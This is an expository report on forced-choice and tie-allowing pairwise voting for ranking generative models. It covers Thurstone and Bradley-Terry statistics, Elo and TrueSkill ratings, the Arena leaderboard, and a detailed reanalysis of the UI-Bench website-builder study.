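# Forced-Choice Pairwise Voting on Generative Model Outputs, and What Changes When Ties Are Not Allowed

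## How votes between two outputs become a ranking

Pairwise voting is a method for ranking generative models. A rater sees two outputs that different models produced for the same request and votes for the better one. A formula then converts thousands of these votes into scores that determine the ranking. In a forced choice, the rater must pick one of the two outputs. Other studies let raters declare a tie when they find neither output better. Allowing ties affects how raters behave, how analysts count the votes and how much readers should trust the ranking.

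Psychologists used pairwise comparisons in the 1920s to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the quality of handwriting. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that the largest public ranking of models now uses. That ranking began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, and is now called Arena. People also use "arena" to mean any public website where visitors vote on anonymous pairs of outputs.

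### A single vote

A visitor to Arena types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of the answers. After the vote, the site reveals which models wrote them and draws a new pair for the next request, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). The names stay hidden until then because a rater who knows that one answer comes from a famous company may vote for the company. Under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, votes on named models do not count toward the ranking.

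Visitors also write the prompts. The site described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) offers no ready-made ones, so that requests resemble those people make in ordinary use. A visitor who cannot decide after the first pair of answers can keep chatting until they prefer one model. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most visitors evidently stopped after the first pair.

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) covers the platform's first week, with nine models and 4,700 votes. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Arena also had separate leaderboards for images, video, web development and other tasks. The company says it has tens of millions of visitors a month, according to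 the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Arena is now also a business. Model developers pay for detailed analyses of its users' judgments, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put its annualized revenue at $100 million in June 2026. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion that October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Developers also test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and only the models they later release can receive a public score. If a developer tests several variants and releases the highest scorer, that variant's test score will tend to be a little too high, because it probably benefited from luck as well as quality.

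### Why pairs and not marks out of ten

Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because they found it difficult to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. If raters instead scored each output out of ten, a seven would mean different things to different people, and each rater would have to remember what a seven meant from one output to the next.

In *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) warn that even carefully trained participants use a rating scale differently from one another, and that one participant may use it differently on another day. They work mostly on image quality, where rating scales have long been used. Their example is LIVE, a popular collection of image ratings. Its makers gathered scores in seven sessions, one for each type of distortion, and then needed eight further experiments to align the seven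 scales. In a pairwise vote, the rater sees both outputs and doesn't have to remember a scale.

Among n models there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 90,951 for Arena's 427 models. Nine million votes, spread evenly, would give each pair only about a hundred. Each vote also records only which output won, not how clearly it won. Estimating the size of a difference from the frequency of wins therefore requires a theory of how raters choose.

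### Thurstone's account of a choice

People who compare the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions sometimes change their verdict. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), explained this by supposing that the perceived excellence of each specimen varies around a typical value, following a bell curve. Each comparison takes one random draw from each specimen's curve, and the specimen with the higher draw wins. The better specimen wins nearly every time if the curves hardly overlap, but only a little more than half the time if they overlap heavily.

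In the simplest version of the theory both curves have the same spread, σ, and the fluctuations are independent. If q_A and q_B are the typical values, then

P(A beats B) = Φ( (q_A − q_B) / (σ√2) )

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The √2 is there because two draws fluctuate instead of one. Run backwards, the formula turns a share of votes into a distance: an output that wins 60% of its comparisons has a typical quality about 0.36σ above its rival's. That is a small gap, and a rater who meets the pair once could easily see it the other way round.

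The theory measures a difference in quality only relative to the spread of judgments around it. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, in order of increasing quality, where judgments of the better specimens also vary more. The gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B, but the better specimen wins 71% of the votes in both comparisons because the spread grows along with the gap. Equal vote shares therefore mean equal differences in quality only if the spreads are equal, which is a strong assumption for outputs as varied as a poem and a tax calculation.

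Thurstone wrote his law for a single observer who judges each pair many times. He thought it was safe to extend it to a crowd unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". This exception matters for votes on models because if half the raters strongly prefer long answers and the other half strongly dislike them, a long answer and a short one will split the votes evenly, just as two indistinguishable answers would.

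The other concession concerns ties. Thurstone's law applies where "no 'equal' judgments are allowed", and it assumes that a rater who perceives any difference, however small, votes accordingly. He thought this "probably not absolutely correct" for very small differences, but he expected the error to be minor and left it out of his analysis. That was surely right for outputs of clearly different quality, but when two strong models give nearly the same answer, most of the differences raters see may be very small.

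### The Bradley-Terry formula and the Elo scale

The Bradley-Terry model rests on the same idea with slightly different mathematics. It gives each model a strength, ξ, and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B))

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk consider the choice between this formula and Thurstone's a matter of preference. In their basic form, both allow only a win or a loss, though statisticians have since added versions with a term for ties.

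A model that wins 60% of its votes against another has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and under Bradley-Terry these odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 and B beats C at odds of 1.5, then A should beat C at odds of 2.25, or in 69% of votes. This lets a ranking place two models that raters have seldom or never compared. The same rule prevents the ranking from representing cycles. Raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance because a different quality stands out in each comparison, and no single list of strengths can reproduce those preferences.

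Only differences between strengths have any meaning, so the analyst is free to choose the zero point and the unit. Most arenas borrow the unit from chess, where Arpad Elo's rating system uses powers of ten and a divisor of 400:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Solving for the difference gives R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), where p is A's share of the votes. For a 60% share, p / (1 − p) is 1.5, its base-10 logarithm is 0.176, and A's lead is about 70 points. A 56% share gives a lead of about 42 points.

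In this report, the preference margin, δ, is how far a model's share of the votes lies from one half, so a 60% share has δ = 0.10. Thurstone's *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* contains the underlying idea that if two specimens differ only slightly in quality, only a slight majority will favour the better one.

| Share of votes | Preference margin δ | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 7 |
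| 56% | 0.06 | 42 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 70 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 191 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 382 |

Near an even split, one percentage point of the vote is worth about seven Elo points.

### Three ways to compute the ratings

A leaderboard may label its scores "Elo" without using Elo's procedure. Elo's procedure processes votes one at a time, raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's after each vote, by more if the result was a surprise. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once, regardless of order, and finds the strengths that make the whole record most probable. TrueSkill, which Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel published in 2006 for matching players on Xbox Live, represents each model's strength as a bell curve and updates it after every vote. The curve's centre is the estimated strength, and its width is the remaining uncertainty.

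Chatbot Arena started with Elo but replaced it within the year. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players, who improve and decline. LMSYS, the team behind the site, explained the change in *Chatbot Arena* (2023): most language models do not change once released, the team had the complete record of votes, and the Elo ratings had fluctuated considerably. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), Tang, Zhang and colleagues used several rating systems to predict each next vote in three arena datasets. TrueSkill and a vote-by-vote form of Bradley-Terry did about equally well, while Elo trailed the other systems by a median of 3.6 percentage points.

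A Bradley-Terry fit depends on each model staying the same, but developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. When LMSYS separated the votes for two versions of GPT-4, the older version had a rating of 1201 and the newer one 1152, a gap that corresponds to a 57% share of votes for the older version. LMSYS could not at first tell whether the gap reflected a real preference, because the voters might have changed between the two periods and the older version had not been compared with models added later. The team put the older version back on the site to collect new votes, and after the first thousand its results were holding up.

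### What the interval around a rating means

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so another batch of votes would give a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If someone repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rating.

One common way to compute a confidence interval for the ratings is the bootstrap. In the version Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk describe, the analyst draws participants at random from the real data, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then fits the ratings again. The analyst repeats this 500 or more times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

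In October 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) gave one version of Claude Opus 4.1 a rating of 1484 ± 7 based on 9,408 votes. A rough calculation gives the same margin. With that many votes and a nearly even split, chance alone moves the vote share by about one percentage point in either direction, which corresponds to seven Elo points. Halving the interval would take four times as many votes.

Gaps between the leading models have shrunk. In Chatbot Arena's first week, at the end of April 2023, the top model led the second by 87 points, which predicts a 62% share of the votes between them. In November 2026 the lead was 7 points, 1,527 against 1,520, which predicts 51%. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) sensibly advised readers to regard the two as close. Even the fifteenth model was only 34 points below the first, so raters comparing those two should prefer the leader about 55% of the time.

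The interval around a rating accounts only for random variation in which votes were collected. If voters have unusual tastes or tend to pick the answer on the left, the rating will be biased, and more votes will only narrow the interval around the biased value. The way ties are handled can also bias ratings.

### Two buttons, three or four

A forced-choice study has two buttons, one for each output. A three-button study adds "tie". Chiang and colleagues gave their visitors four buttons, adding both "tie" and "both are bad". Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk generally recommend two buttons, arguing that ties complicate the statistical model. Under any of these formats, volunteers can also leave without voting. LMArena told its visitors that there was no pressure to vote if they were unsure.

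A decisive vote is one that names a winner. The tie rate is the share of votes in which the rater chose a tie option, and it was roughly 30 to 40% in the three datasets that Tang and colleagues studied.

Suppose 1,000 raters compare models A and B, and 360 vote for A, 240 vote for B, and 400 press "tie". A has 60% of the decisive votes, a lead of 70 Elo points. If the analyst counts each tie as half a win for both models, as LMSYS did, A has 560 wins out of 1,000, and its lead falls to 42 points. Without a tie button, the 400 undecided raters must pick a side. A ends up with about 56% of the votes if they pick at random, or 60% if they favor A as strongly as the other 600 did.

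## A complete study without a tie option: UI-Bench

UI-Bench ranks tools that turn a written description into a website or an app. Sam Jung, Agustin Garcinuno and Spencer Mateega published it in August 2025 for AfterQuery, a San Francisco company that supplies training and evaluation data to AI developers. Mateega is the company's co-founder and chief executive, according to AfterQuery's *About* page. Raters in the study had no tie button, and the team described the procedure in enough detail to follow it from the first brief to the final ranking.

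Ten tools each built one site for each of 30 prompts, for a total of 300 sites. The team invited 194 professionals to compare the sites and collected 4,075 votes.

### The briefs and the vote

The prompts imitate briefs that clients send to designers. A language model wrote them to the team's instructions, six in each of five categories: marketing pages, blogs, portfolios, online shops and local services. Two thirds ask for websites and one third for web apps that store data. Each brief describes the business, the site's purpose and the mood it should convey. Some also list required content, but the instructions ruled out directions about layout. For example, one brief for a studio that builds first products for startups asks for a portfolio with a grid of case studies, each short enough to read in a minute, but leaves the grid's appearance to the tool.

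For each vote, a rater viewed, in full-screen, two sites that different tools had built from the same brief. The study hid the tools' names and randomized which site appeared on the left. Raters answered the question "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" by pressing one of two buttons.

Raters answer this question with a single decision, weighing looks, text and fit to the brief as they would at work. But a rater who would be embarrassed to deliver either site still has to choose one, and that vote looks the same as a vote between two excellent sites. UI-Bench can therefore show which tool professionals prefer, but not whether any tool is good enough for paying clients.

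Random placement matters more in a forced choice than with a tie button. Some raters who see no difference will probably choose by habit, such as taking the site on the left. This tendency to favor one position regardless of quality is called position bias. If each tool appears on the left about half the time, the habit adds noise to the votes but helps every tool equally.

UI-Bench planned two sessions of 30 votes per rater, with an optional third, and recommended a day between sessions. Splitting the work this way is a reasonable precaution against fatigue. Participation was voluntary, so raters did not have to cast all 60 votes.

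### Choosing pairs and computing ratings

UI-Bench chose its pairs adaptively, so earlier votes influenced which comparisons raters saw next. It did this because some votes are more informative than others. If one tool beats another 90% of the time, the next vote between them will very likely go the same way and add little information. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first tool wins. That product is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a 90% favorite, so a vote on the lopsided pair provides about a third as much information.

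However, a scheduler that selects evenly matched tools more often also selects more of the pairs on which raters are most likely to see no difference. When ties are not allowed, a vote on such a pair may be a guess, yet the formula counts it as especially informative.

Adaptive pairing also affects raw win rates, which, unlike the ratings, do not adjust for the strength of opponents. A strong tool that mostly meets other strong tools will win less often than it would against the whole field.

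UI-Bench computes its ratings with a method derived from TrueSkill. The usual settings start each competitor at a rating of 25 with an uncertainty of 8.33. After a vote between two new tools, the winner's rating rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both uncertainties shrink to 7.2. Later votes move the ratings less, although an upset still moves them more than an expected result.

TrueSkill can model a draw as two performances that differ by less than a set margin. UI-Bench turned draws off, which sets the margin to zero. The probability of a win then follows Thurstone's formula, with the spread β, usually 4.17, in place of σ. The formula doesn't account for indifference, so a voter's guess counts as an ordinary win.

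The analyst sets β in advance rather than estimating it from the votes, so each vote in a forced-choice study reduces the uncertainty around a rating, even if the raters contradict one another. If every rater had flipped a coin, the ten ratings would have stayed close together, but their intervals would still have narrowed. Narrow intervals are therefore not evidence that the raters could see a difference.

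### How far 4,075 votes go

Four thousand votes is a respectable total for a study with expert raters, but it leaves relatively few for each rater, tool and prompt.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Votes per invited rater | 4,075 / 194 | 21 |
| Appearances per tool | 4,075 × 2 / 10 | 815 |
| Appearances per tool on each prompt | 815 / 30 | 27 |
| Votes per pair of tools | 4,075 / 45 | 91 |
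| Votes per pair of tools on each prompt | 91 / 30 | 3 |

The first row assumes that all 194 people voted, in which case the average rater completed less than one of the two suggested sessions of 30 votes. If everyone had cast 60 votes, the total would have been 11,640, so the study collected about 35% of that. The same total could also have come from 68 people who each completed both sessions, with no votes from the other 126. The ranking would then represent the tastes of 68 professionals, and because one person's votes tend to resemble each other, the 4,075 votes would carry less information than 4,075 independent votes.

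With 815 appearances per tool, the win rates are fairly precise, with a margin of error of about three percentage points in either direction. For a single pair of tools, 91 votes give a margin of about ten points. The adaptive schedule will have given some pairs more votes and others fewer.

Three votes are too few to show which of two sites is better, because even if raters cannot tell the sites apart and guess, all three votes will agree a quarter of the time. UI-Bench can support a claim that one tool generally does better than another, but not a claim about which tool built the better version of a given portfolio page.

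The results also depend partly on luck because each tool built only one site per brief and might do better or worse on a second attempt. Adding raters would help compare the existing 300 sites more precisely, but it would not show how much a tool's output varies.

### Is the first place secure?

Orchids, a tool that builds complete web apps, came first. It won 67.5% of its comparisons, and the runner-up won 57.1%. The 95% interval for Orchids' rating runs from 26.61 to 33.55, and the runner-up's runs from 24.11 to 30.81. The midpoints of these intervals are 30.08 and 27.46, a difference of 2.62 points.

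The intervals overlap over more than half their length, and a cautious reader might conclude that the study could not separate the two tools. Overlap alone is not a good test, because two ratings can differ reliably even if their intervals overlap a little. It is better to compare the lead with its own uncertainty. The intervals imply uncertainties of about 1.77 and 1.71 for the two ratings. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty of the lead is

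√(1.77² + 1.71²) = 2.46

A lead of 2.62 is barely larger than that. Taken at face value, these figures imply a probability of about 86% that Orchids is the better tool, which is suggestive but well short of the usual standard.

The win rates support a much firmer conclusion. With 815 appearances each, the intervals are roughly 64 to 71% for Orchids and 54 to 61% for the runner-up, and they do not overlap. The comparison is imperfect because the two tools did not face identical sets of opponents, but it is hard to see how the same votes could leave the ratings so much less certain than the win rates.

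A likely explanation is that the published uncertainty describes a tool's rating on one prompt, while the published rating is the mean over 30 prompts. TrueSkill's arithmetic supports this. Each tool appeared 27 times on each prompt, and with TrueSkill's usual starting settings, 27 votes against evenly matched opponents reduce a tool's uncertainty from 8.33 to about 1.7. If all 815 appearances had gone into a single rating, the uncertainty would have fallen well below 1.7, to about 0.3, or to about 0.8 with the small allowance that TrueSkill normally adds for players whose skill changes over time.

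If this explanation is right, the uncertainty of the mean is 1.7 divided by √30, or about 0.31. The intervals then shrink to 29.4–30.7 for Orchids and 26.8–28.1 for the runner-up, and no longer overlap. This explanation is inferred from the size of the numbers and assumes the team used something close to the usual settings. But it would reconcile the ratings with the win rates, which the published intervals do not do.

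The narrower intervals would apply only to these 30 prompts. Someone choosing a tool for a new brief needs to know how much the lead varies from prompt to prompt. Orchids might win by a wide margin on portfolios and lose on online shops. With 30 prompts, a mean lead of 2.62 would be indistinguishable from zero if the lead had a standard deviation above about 7 points across prompts. On TrueSkill's usual scale, 7 points is the difference between an even contest and winning 88% of votes, so the two tools would have to trade places by large margins from one brief to another. The 30 separate ratings for each tool would show whether they do.

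Orchids probably built the set of sites that these raters preferred. Its rank is less certain than the win rates suggest, because the intervals on those rates ignore the similarity among one person's votes and the variation between prompts, but it is probably more certain than the published intervals suggest.

### How many of the votes were guesses?

None of these calculations can show how often a rater saw no difference and picked a site anyway. A comparison group with a tie button would have given an estimate, but Jung and colleagues report no such group.

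Two other studies give a rough idea of the possible range. *From Prompt to Product* (Ortiz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) compared apps from Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio, three tools of the same general kind. Raters answered on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. Across 1,071 comparisons in which both apps loaded, the published win rates imply that about 27% had no winner on visual appeal. For the same pairs, about 39% had no winner on trust, so the share without a winner evidently depends on the question as well as the pair.

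Ties can also be much rarer when the quality gap is large. In *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), designers compared a model with a version that the team had trained further on design repairs. In 100 comparisons, they preferred the further-trained version 90 times and the original twice, and declared eight ties.

If a tie option would have drawn between 8 and 27% of UI-Bench's 4,075 votes, roughly 330 to 1,100 of them would have been ties. This range is only a rough guide, because the professionals in UI-Bench may have noticed more than the general public that Ortiz and colleagues recruited, and the question about delivering to a client may have been easier or harder to answer than one about visual appeal.

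At the upper end, guessing could noticeably affect the results. If 27% of the votes on each tool were guesses that split evenly, Orchids' 67.5% would correspond to 74% among raters with a real preference, and the runner-up's 57.1% to about 60%. Guessing would then have reduced the gap from 14 points to 10 without changing the order. The reduction would be smaller if undecided raters leaned slightly toward the better site. The greater danger is a shared habit unrelated to quality, such as always choosing the more colorful site when in doubt, because random placement cannot cancel it and it could push a tool up the ranking.

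Repeated pairs would have helped to identify such votes. If a rater sees the same two sites again with left and right swapped, a rater with a real preference should usually choose the same site, while one who guessed will switch about half the time. UI-Bench does not report any repeated pairs or how often different raters agreed.

The existing votes might still allow a rough check on agreement. Among pairs of sites with three votes from different people, about 25% should be unanimous if everyone guessed, 44% if raters favor the better site three times out of four, and 73% if they favor it nine times out of ten. An adaptive schedule complicates this test because earlier votes may affect which pairs receive a third, but a result close to 25% would be a clear warning that raters were guessing.

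The session plan is equally hard to evaluate. Without results by session, nobody can tell whether votes became less consistent toward the thirtieth comparison or whether the recommended day of rest made a difference. The effect of leaving out a tie button is also hard to evaluate. UI-Bench produced a plausible ranking with this session plan and no tie button, but that doesn't show that either choice improved the result.

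### What happened to the benchmark

Researchers could use the votes to answer several of these questions. At publication, the team released the prompts and a public leaderboard and promised to release the generated sites soon. AfterQuery's catalogue of open data, *LLM training datasets and open benchmarks*, lists the 30 prompts but neither the sites nor the votes. The prompts have no published license. By May 2026, the leaderboards in AfterQuery's *Research & Blog* included four other benchmarks but not UI-Bench.

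Kevin, a co-founder of Orchids, had already used the ranking in marketing. He introduced the product on the launch site Product Hunt as state of the art in "UI and full stack capability", citing first places on UI-Bench and on Design Arena, a public voting site for AI-generated designs. UI-Bench supports only the UI part of that claim, because its raters judged which site they would deliver, and the study did not set out to test whether databases, logins or payments worked.

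AfterQuery's next benchmark for app builders, *App-Bench*, tested those functions without preference votes. Two developers checked each app against a list of 20 to 40 required features, marked each feature pass or fail, and reviewed any disagreement together. Looks counted only if they stopped a feature from working. Orchids came first again, with 76.8% of the points. This is good evidence for Orchids but little evidence about whether the votes in UI-Bench are reliable, since the two benchmarks measure different things.

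Jung and colleagues named a comparison with human-made designs as a next step. The *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), a separate project by Contra Labs and BenchFlow, includes one. Its raters vote on designs for real client briefs without knowing who or what made them. In November 2026, the human designs ranked second with an Elo rating of 1739, behind an unreleased system called Gestalt at 1931 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 1713. With a 26-point lead, the human design would be expected to win about 54% of votes against Claude's. A human baseline makes a relative ranking more useful because a tool that beats nine others may still not be good enough to deliver client work, which is less of a concern if it matches professionals.

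## Choosing the answer buttons and knowing what a tie records

UI-Bench gave raters only two buttons, so they could not record that they saw no difference. Other studies offer as many as seven. Each extra button distinguishes cases that would otherwise be recorded as the same vote, but it also gives raters another option to consider and analysts another kind of vote to count.

### The formats in use

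| Format | Buttons | What looks the same in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A, B | A strong preference, a weak one and a guess |
| Two buttons and a skip | A, B, skip | Seeing no difference and not wanting to answer |
| One tie button | A, B, tie | Two excellent outputs and two useless ones |
| Tie and rejection | A, B, tie, both are bad | Two equally bad outputs, and two bad outputs of which one is clearly worse |
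| Good and bad ties | A, B, both good, both bad | Two good outputs of equal quality, and two good outputs with a slight favorite |
| Graded preference | A much better, A better, tie, both are bad, B better, B much better | A large difference, and a rater who is fond of strong verdicts |

A forced choice is quick to answer, and every vote fits the Bradley-Terry formula without modification. It suits a question like UI-Bench's because a designer with two drafts can deliver only one.

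In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Visitors can vote for either answer or skip, and the site discards the skips, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). These votes have counted toward the public rankings since May 2026. Skipping spares undecided raters from guessing, but raters may also skip because they are in a hurry or don't know the topic. Unless a study publishes the number of skips, readers cannot tell how many raters had no preference.

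Arena found what it described as a new bias toward the model on the left in votes from direct chats, and it added a term to its Bradley-Terry fit to remove the bias. The missing tie button may be the cause, or visitors who had come to chat may have paid less attention to an unexpected comparison in the middle of a conversation.

A tie button records indifference directly. Judge Arena, where visitors compared AI models that grade other models' work, offered A, B and tie. In *Add "both bad" option*, the user ChuckMcSneed asked for a button to reject both. A developer at Atla, the company behind the site, replied that A, B and tie already cover every outcome without overlap, and that adding "both bad" would lead to "both good" and "both mediocre" and slow raters down. Another user objected that without that button, a hard task on which every model fails would look like an ordinary tie. The three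 buttons do cover every result of a comparison, but they don't record whether either output is good enough, which is what "both bad" would add.

On Arena's usual four-button form, raters use a single click to judge both which answer is better and whether either is acceptable. LMArena left visitors to decide when two answers are poor enough to click "both are bad," so that button has no fixed meaning. It also hides preferences, since a rater who finds both answers unacceptable may still think one is much closer to being right.

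Even with its own button, a "both are bad" vote may not be treated differently from a tie in the ranking. Rating code quoted in the online discussion *Human level representation?* treats it as an ordinary tie, so two bad answers count the same as two good ones. One participant suggested counting each "both are bad" vote as a win for an imaginary human opponent over both models. That would put a standard of acceptability on the same scale as the models, but the standard would need to stay constant.

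Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, replaced the plain tie button with "both good" and "both bad". More than 1,900 raters made over 120,000 comparisons of synthetic speech from seven systems in ten Indian languages. The two buttons distinguish shared success from shared failure, but a rater who finds two recordings equally mediocre has no accurate answer. Anand and colleagues do not report how often raters used either button or how those votes counted toward the ranking.

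Their raters then judged the same recordings on six qualities, including intelligibility and liveliness. The software locked the overall vote before showing these questions, so raters could not change it to fit their detailed answers. A statistical model given only these six judgments picked the preferred system 86% of the time in languages it had not been trained on.

Graded buttons record how strongly a voter prefers the winner. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a site for a Chinese audience where voters can mark either model as "better" or "much better". The team expected that hesitant voters would find it easier to pick a winner if they could say the difference was small. Ordinary ties made up 8.6% of the site's votes, compared with 18.8% in a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena, and "both are bad" made up 6.3%, compared with 17.2%.

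Zheng and colleagues consider the new buttons the most likely cause, but the two sites also had different visitors, languages and models, and 68% of the Chinese site's prompts were requests for information. Those other differences are hard to dismiss because "both are bad" votes fell steeply. A milder way to name a winner should mainly attract raters who see a small difference between the answers, and much less those who find both unacceptable. The team counted a "better" vote as three quarters of a win, but ignoring the strength of preference hardly changed the order of the models.

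NVIDIA's *Arena* documents an evaluation tool with seven buttons, the most of any form here. They are five grades from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", a "both bad" option, and a skip. A "both bad" vote lowers the ratings of both models. Ratings therefore reflect the rejection, but they also depend on which prompts a model happened to receive, since a run of very hard ones will lower any model's rating. All ratings also depend on how strict the raters are.

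### Two thresholds behind one click

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe a rejection with a simple rule. If q_A and q_B are the qualities that a rater perceives in two answers, and r is the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable, then the rater presses "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

An ordinary tie involves a different quantity, the tie threshold, which is the smallest perceived difference at which a rater names a winner when a tie is allowed. With t for the tie threshold, the rater presses "tie" when

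|q_A − q_B| < t

Suppose r is 50 and t is 5 on a hundred-point scale. Two answers worth 80 and 78 produce a tie. Two answers worth 40 and 20 produce a rejection, although the rater clearly prefers the first. Two answers worth 40 and 38 satisfy both rules, so raters may well differ in which button they press.

The two thresholds can move independently. A rater can become stricter about what is acceptable while staying just as willing to pick a winner between two good answers. An analyst who pools ties with rejections cannot tell which threshold has moved.

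### Does a tie mean that two models are equally good?

Rating systems taken from chess treat a draw as evidence of equal strength. Suppose model A is rated 100 points above model B. Under Elo's formula, A's expected score is 64%, but a draw counts as only 50%. With a step size of 32 points per game, a common value in chess, A loses 4.5 points and B gains 4.5. If the prompt asked for the capital of France and both models answered correctly, the draw is no reason to change their ratings.

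Tang and colleagues tested whether adjusting ratings after a draw helps by repeating their vote-by-vote predictions without those adjustments. They predicted draws as well as wins. Their three Chatbot Arena datasets contain 106,000 text votes, 24,000 votes on models that search the web and 30,000 votes on models that interpret images.

Predictions improved by an average of 3.0% with Elo, 1.1% with Bradley-Terry, 0.7% with Glicko-2 (a relative of Elo that also tracks each rating's uncertainty) and 0.5% with TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from having fewer updates. Predictions of the draws also improved.

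These gains are relative, and they are small in absolute terms. In the search dataset, for example, the Bradley-Terry ratings predicted 46.3% of outcomes with draw updates and 47.3% without them. The result is still a problem for the chess interpretation, because using the third of votes that were draws should improve the predictions, and here it made them slightly worse.

Tang and colleagues suspected that draws depend more on the prompt than on the models. They had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with the lowest difficulty grade, so if about 35% of all votes are draws, about 48% of votes on the easiest prompts would be. Draws were also 1.35 times as likely on the least subjective prompts, such as questions with one correct answer. Most other grades made no clear difference, though highly subjective prompts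 produced somewhat fewer draws.

The gap between the two models' ratings had little bearing on how often votes ended in a draw. Among the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, draws occurred at between 0.89 and 0.96 times the usual rate. Among the other votes, the ratio stayed close to 1.

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) found an apparently opposite pattern, with ties more common between closely matched Chatbot Arena models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for close pairs, those with a preference margin of at most 0.10. Across all these pairs, the tie rate and the margin had a correlation of −0.575.

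The two studies probably differ partly because they count different things as ties. Tang and colleagues mention only left, right and draw, and don't say what happened to "both are bad" votes. Their draws make up 30 to 40% of the votes, though. In the log that Chen and colleagues analyzed, ordinary ties made up 18.7% of all votes and "both are bad" 17.0%, or 35.7% together, so Tang's draws almost certainly include "both are bad" votes. Lee doesn't define a tie in this analysis either, but the median of 11.4% is so far below 35.7% that it most likely covers only ordinary ties.

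Rejections depend on whether the answers are good enough, which need not be related to how close they are. Counting rejections together with ordinary ties therefore dilutes any effect of closeness. If ordinary ties make up 21% of votes on close pairs and 11% on other pairs, they are 1.9 times as common on the close ones. If rejections make up another 17% of votes on every pair, the totals become 38% and 28%, and the ratio falls to 1.4.

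The same pooling may hide part of the effect of easy prompts. Very hard prompts should produce fewer ordinary ties but more "both are bad" votes, and the two changes partly cancel. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" made up 14.7% of votes on easy English prompts. If draws of both kinds reach 48% on the easiest prompts, ordinary ties must account for about 33%, nearly twice their usual share. This figure is rough because the two studies define an easy prompt differently.

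The studies also use different units of analysis. Lee calculates a tie rate for each pair of models, averaged over hundreds of prompts, which hides any effect of the prompt. Tang analyzes individual votes, each linked to its prompt, so only Tang's analysis could detect the effect of easy prompts. This difference does not explain the disagreement about closeness, because Tang's team also averaged over prompts when it grouped votes by rating gap.

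A difference in the range of gaps between models may explain more of it. In Lee's median pair, the better model won 82% of the decisive votes. In Chen's much larger log, the stronger model won only 67%, even after the team excluded pairs less than 20 rating points apart. If most votes in Tang's data also involve fairly well-matched models, closeness varies too little among them to make much difference, and an effect should appear mainly among the most lopsided pairs, which is where Tang's team found one.

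Lee reports elsewhere in the paper that 34 pairs were well sampled, only six of them close. With 34 pairs, the 95% interval around Lee's correlation of −0.575 runs from about −0.29 to −0.77, so the correlation is fairly certain to be negative, but its strength is unclear.

A single tie is thus mostly evidence about the prompt. A high rate of ordinary ties over hundreds of varied prompts is some evidence that two models are close, provided that rejections are counted separately. Easy prompts are of little use in any format. They produce many ties when there is a tie button and probably many guesses when there isn't, and the guesses are harder to recognize.

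### Reading and listening

The tie threshold can also change with the medium. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had one group of raters read 100 pairs of chatbot answers and another group hear them in a synthetic voice. The 94 raters included in the analysis scored each answer on a slider from 1 to 100, then chose A, B or tie.

When raters named a winner, their two scores differed by an average of 41.7 points in text and 27.9 in audio. When they declared a tie, the scores differed by 3.3 points in text and 3.9 in audio. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that people need a larger gap in quality to name a winner in text than in audio.

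The average gap doesn't directly measure the threshold, though, because listeners might have kept the same threshold as readers and heard smaller differences. In that case they should have declared more ties, but apparently they did not. Ties made up between 25% and 30% of the votes in both groups, as calculated from the paper's test statistics. That supports a lower threshold in audio, at least as measured on the slider. Since different people read and listened, listeners may also have perceived the same differences but moved the slider less.

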